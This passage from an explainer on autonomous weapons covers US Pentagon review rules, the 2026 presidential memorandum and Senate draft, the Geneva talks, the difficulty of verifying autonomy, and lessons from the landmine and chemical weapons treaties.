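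Testing has to continue after an army buys a robot, because a software update can change its behaviour. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. How well this works depends on whether testers have enough time and money. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds.

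### The rules in force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to them. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Governments rarely publish such reviews, so civilians who live near the weapons can't judge how thorough the reviews were.

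American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires most of them to go through the senior review, which officials can waive when military need is urgent. The exemptions from review include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The directive does not apply to mines.

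The review has been hard for outsiders to assess. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials later declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Congress has since asked for more information, and the 2026 defence act includes a section on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

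On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

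The memorandum mainly aims to speed up military use of AI. It also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Another provision, which follows the dispute with Anthropic, bars companies from keeping the ability to disable or prevent the use of AI that the armed forces depend on. This would leave the government as the only party able to stop a weapon it had bought. It protects soldiers from a company disabling a system during battle, but it also removes an outside check.

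In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's conditions as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That prediction may be right, but until the new text is public, nobody outside the government can tell whether it weakens the old one.

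A law would be harder to change than a directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how it selected targets. The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft isn't a ban. The House version left more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final act.

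### The Geneva talks

International talks on armed autonomous robots take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want.

Support for new rules is broad. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to adopt a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The United States voted in favour that year but joined the opponents in 2025. Such resolutions are not binding. By the middle of the Geneva conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

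The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Jurist, a legal news site, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision for delaying a ban on weapons that target people.

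The main governments want different things:

- The United States prefers voluntary norms. It expects AI to make attacks more precise, and fears falling behind rivals that it accuses of using autonomous systems with little human oversight.
- Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
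- China has said it would support banning some autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it defined the relevant weapons very narrowly. They would have to be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on this definition would cost China little.
- Ukraine's officials want soldiers to stay involved in decisions to kill. But the country is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming, and in 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous drones were a logical next step. It has little reason to give up an option that Russia would keep.
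- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war for human decisions and that those laws don't settle how much of an attack people may leave to software.

Existing law already bans attacks on civilians, as Russia points out, but it doesn't specify how long an operator must have to check a target or how large an area a robot may search. Armies could interpret it very differently, and detailed limits would make a violation easier to recognise.

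Even a strong agreement in Geneva would not stop a government from using autonomous robots against protesters in peacetime, because the convention covers only armed conflict. Human rights law restricts that use, but a ruler who intends to crush a protest may ignore it.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Suppose a treaty allows armed robots only if a person approves each shot. An inspector visits a depot, watches a robot wait for approval and records that it complies. That night, the owner installs an update that lets the robot fire without approval. The robot looks the same, and the owner can restore the old software before the next visit.

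The US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act fully autonomously, and only policy keeps them in the semi-autonomous category, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software and machines leading to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. Inspectors would then have to examine distant servers as well as robots, and few governments would let a rival's experts study that software for weaknesses.

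In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way to check attacks afterwards. Each time a weapon fired, its owner would store a record of the operator's decision and the data behind it. The owner would also give an outside body a short code calculated from that record. If the owner later altered the record, it would no longer match the code, so investigators could detect the change without having held the secret data.

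This method makes it hard to change past records, but a dishonest owner could program the robot to invent an operator's approval before calculating the code. Engineers could make that harder by building a lock into the gun that opens only when it receives a fresh code from a separate control station. Inspectors could examine the lock, but an owner with a workshop could still replace it. These measures would probably work best against carelessness and small-scale cheating by officers whose government wants to comply.

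Physical limits are easier to check. Satellites and inspectors can count large vehicles near a border, and monitors on the ground can see whether armed robots patrol a demilitarised zone. An agreement to keep armed robots at least 20 kilometres from a border would reduce the danger of accidental clashes whether or not the robots were autonomous.

### Landmines and chemical weapons

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no permanent inspectorate. Members destroy their stockpiles and report on them every year, while campaign groups publish their own findings on mine use. More than 160 states have joined, and together they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The treaty worked partly because mines are recognisable, members had agreed to own almost none, and many armies thought they could manage without them.

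The chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997, has much stronger checks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The inspectors also visit civilian factories, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The treaty generally counts toxic chemicals as weapons if their owner intends to use them as weapons, so it is a useful precedent for robots built from commercial parts.

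Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, but investigators could analyse samples from the sites and later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. A bullet wound doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target, so investigators would need the robot's records, which its owner controls.

Autonomy also has more military value than either weapon. Most armies could give up nerve gas without expecting to lose a war, whereas jamming makes autonomous fire more useful every year. A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore be under great pressure. A ban on targeting people would require armies to give up less, since they could still use autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks.

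### Whether a ban would bind only the scrupulous

Opponents of a ban argue that only honest governments would obey it. If cheating is hard to detect and gives an advantage in battle, the ban would leave the countries that obey it weaker and might encourage an attack on them.

Recent events support part of this argument. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its participation. The five that decided to leave had obeyed the ban for years, but came to see it as a danger when they feared an invasion. A treaty on armed robots could lose members in the same way.

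A ban on robots that choose people as targets can protect people even if some governments reject it. Villagers are safer if the law-abiding army patrolling their village may not use such robots, whatever armies elsewhere do. The main duties of humanitarian law already bind each side regardless of what the other does, so one side's massacres don't entitle the other to kill civilians. Law-abiding states also make mistakes, and most of the proposed limits are meant to prevent mistakes rather than crimes.

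A ban could also affect states and groups that never agreed to it. Manufacturers in member states could no longer legally sell software that selects people as targets, and banks and suppliers might avoid companies that sold it anyway. This would reduce the supply, although militias could still copy a program or write their own.

How much military advantage honest states would give up under a ban depends on its terms. A ban on every autonomous weapon could leave a country unable to stop a large missile attack. States would give up less if the ban covered only autonomous attacks on people, because a defender could still fire automatically at armoured vehicles and send still pictures of people to an operator for approval. The loss would be greatest where jamming cut every link and the attackers came on foot. Ukraine often faces such attacks, so it would find even this narrower ban hard to accept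 while the war continues.
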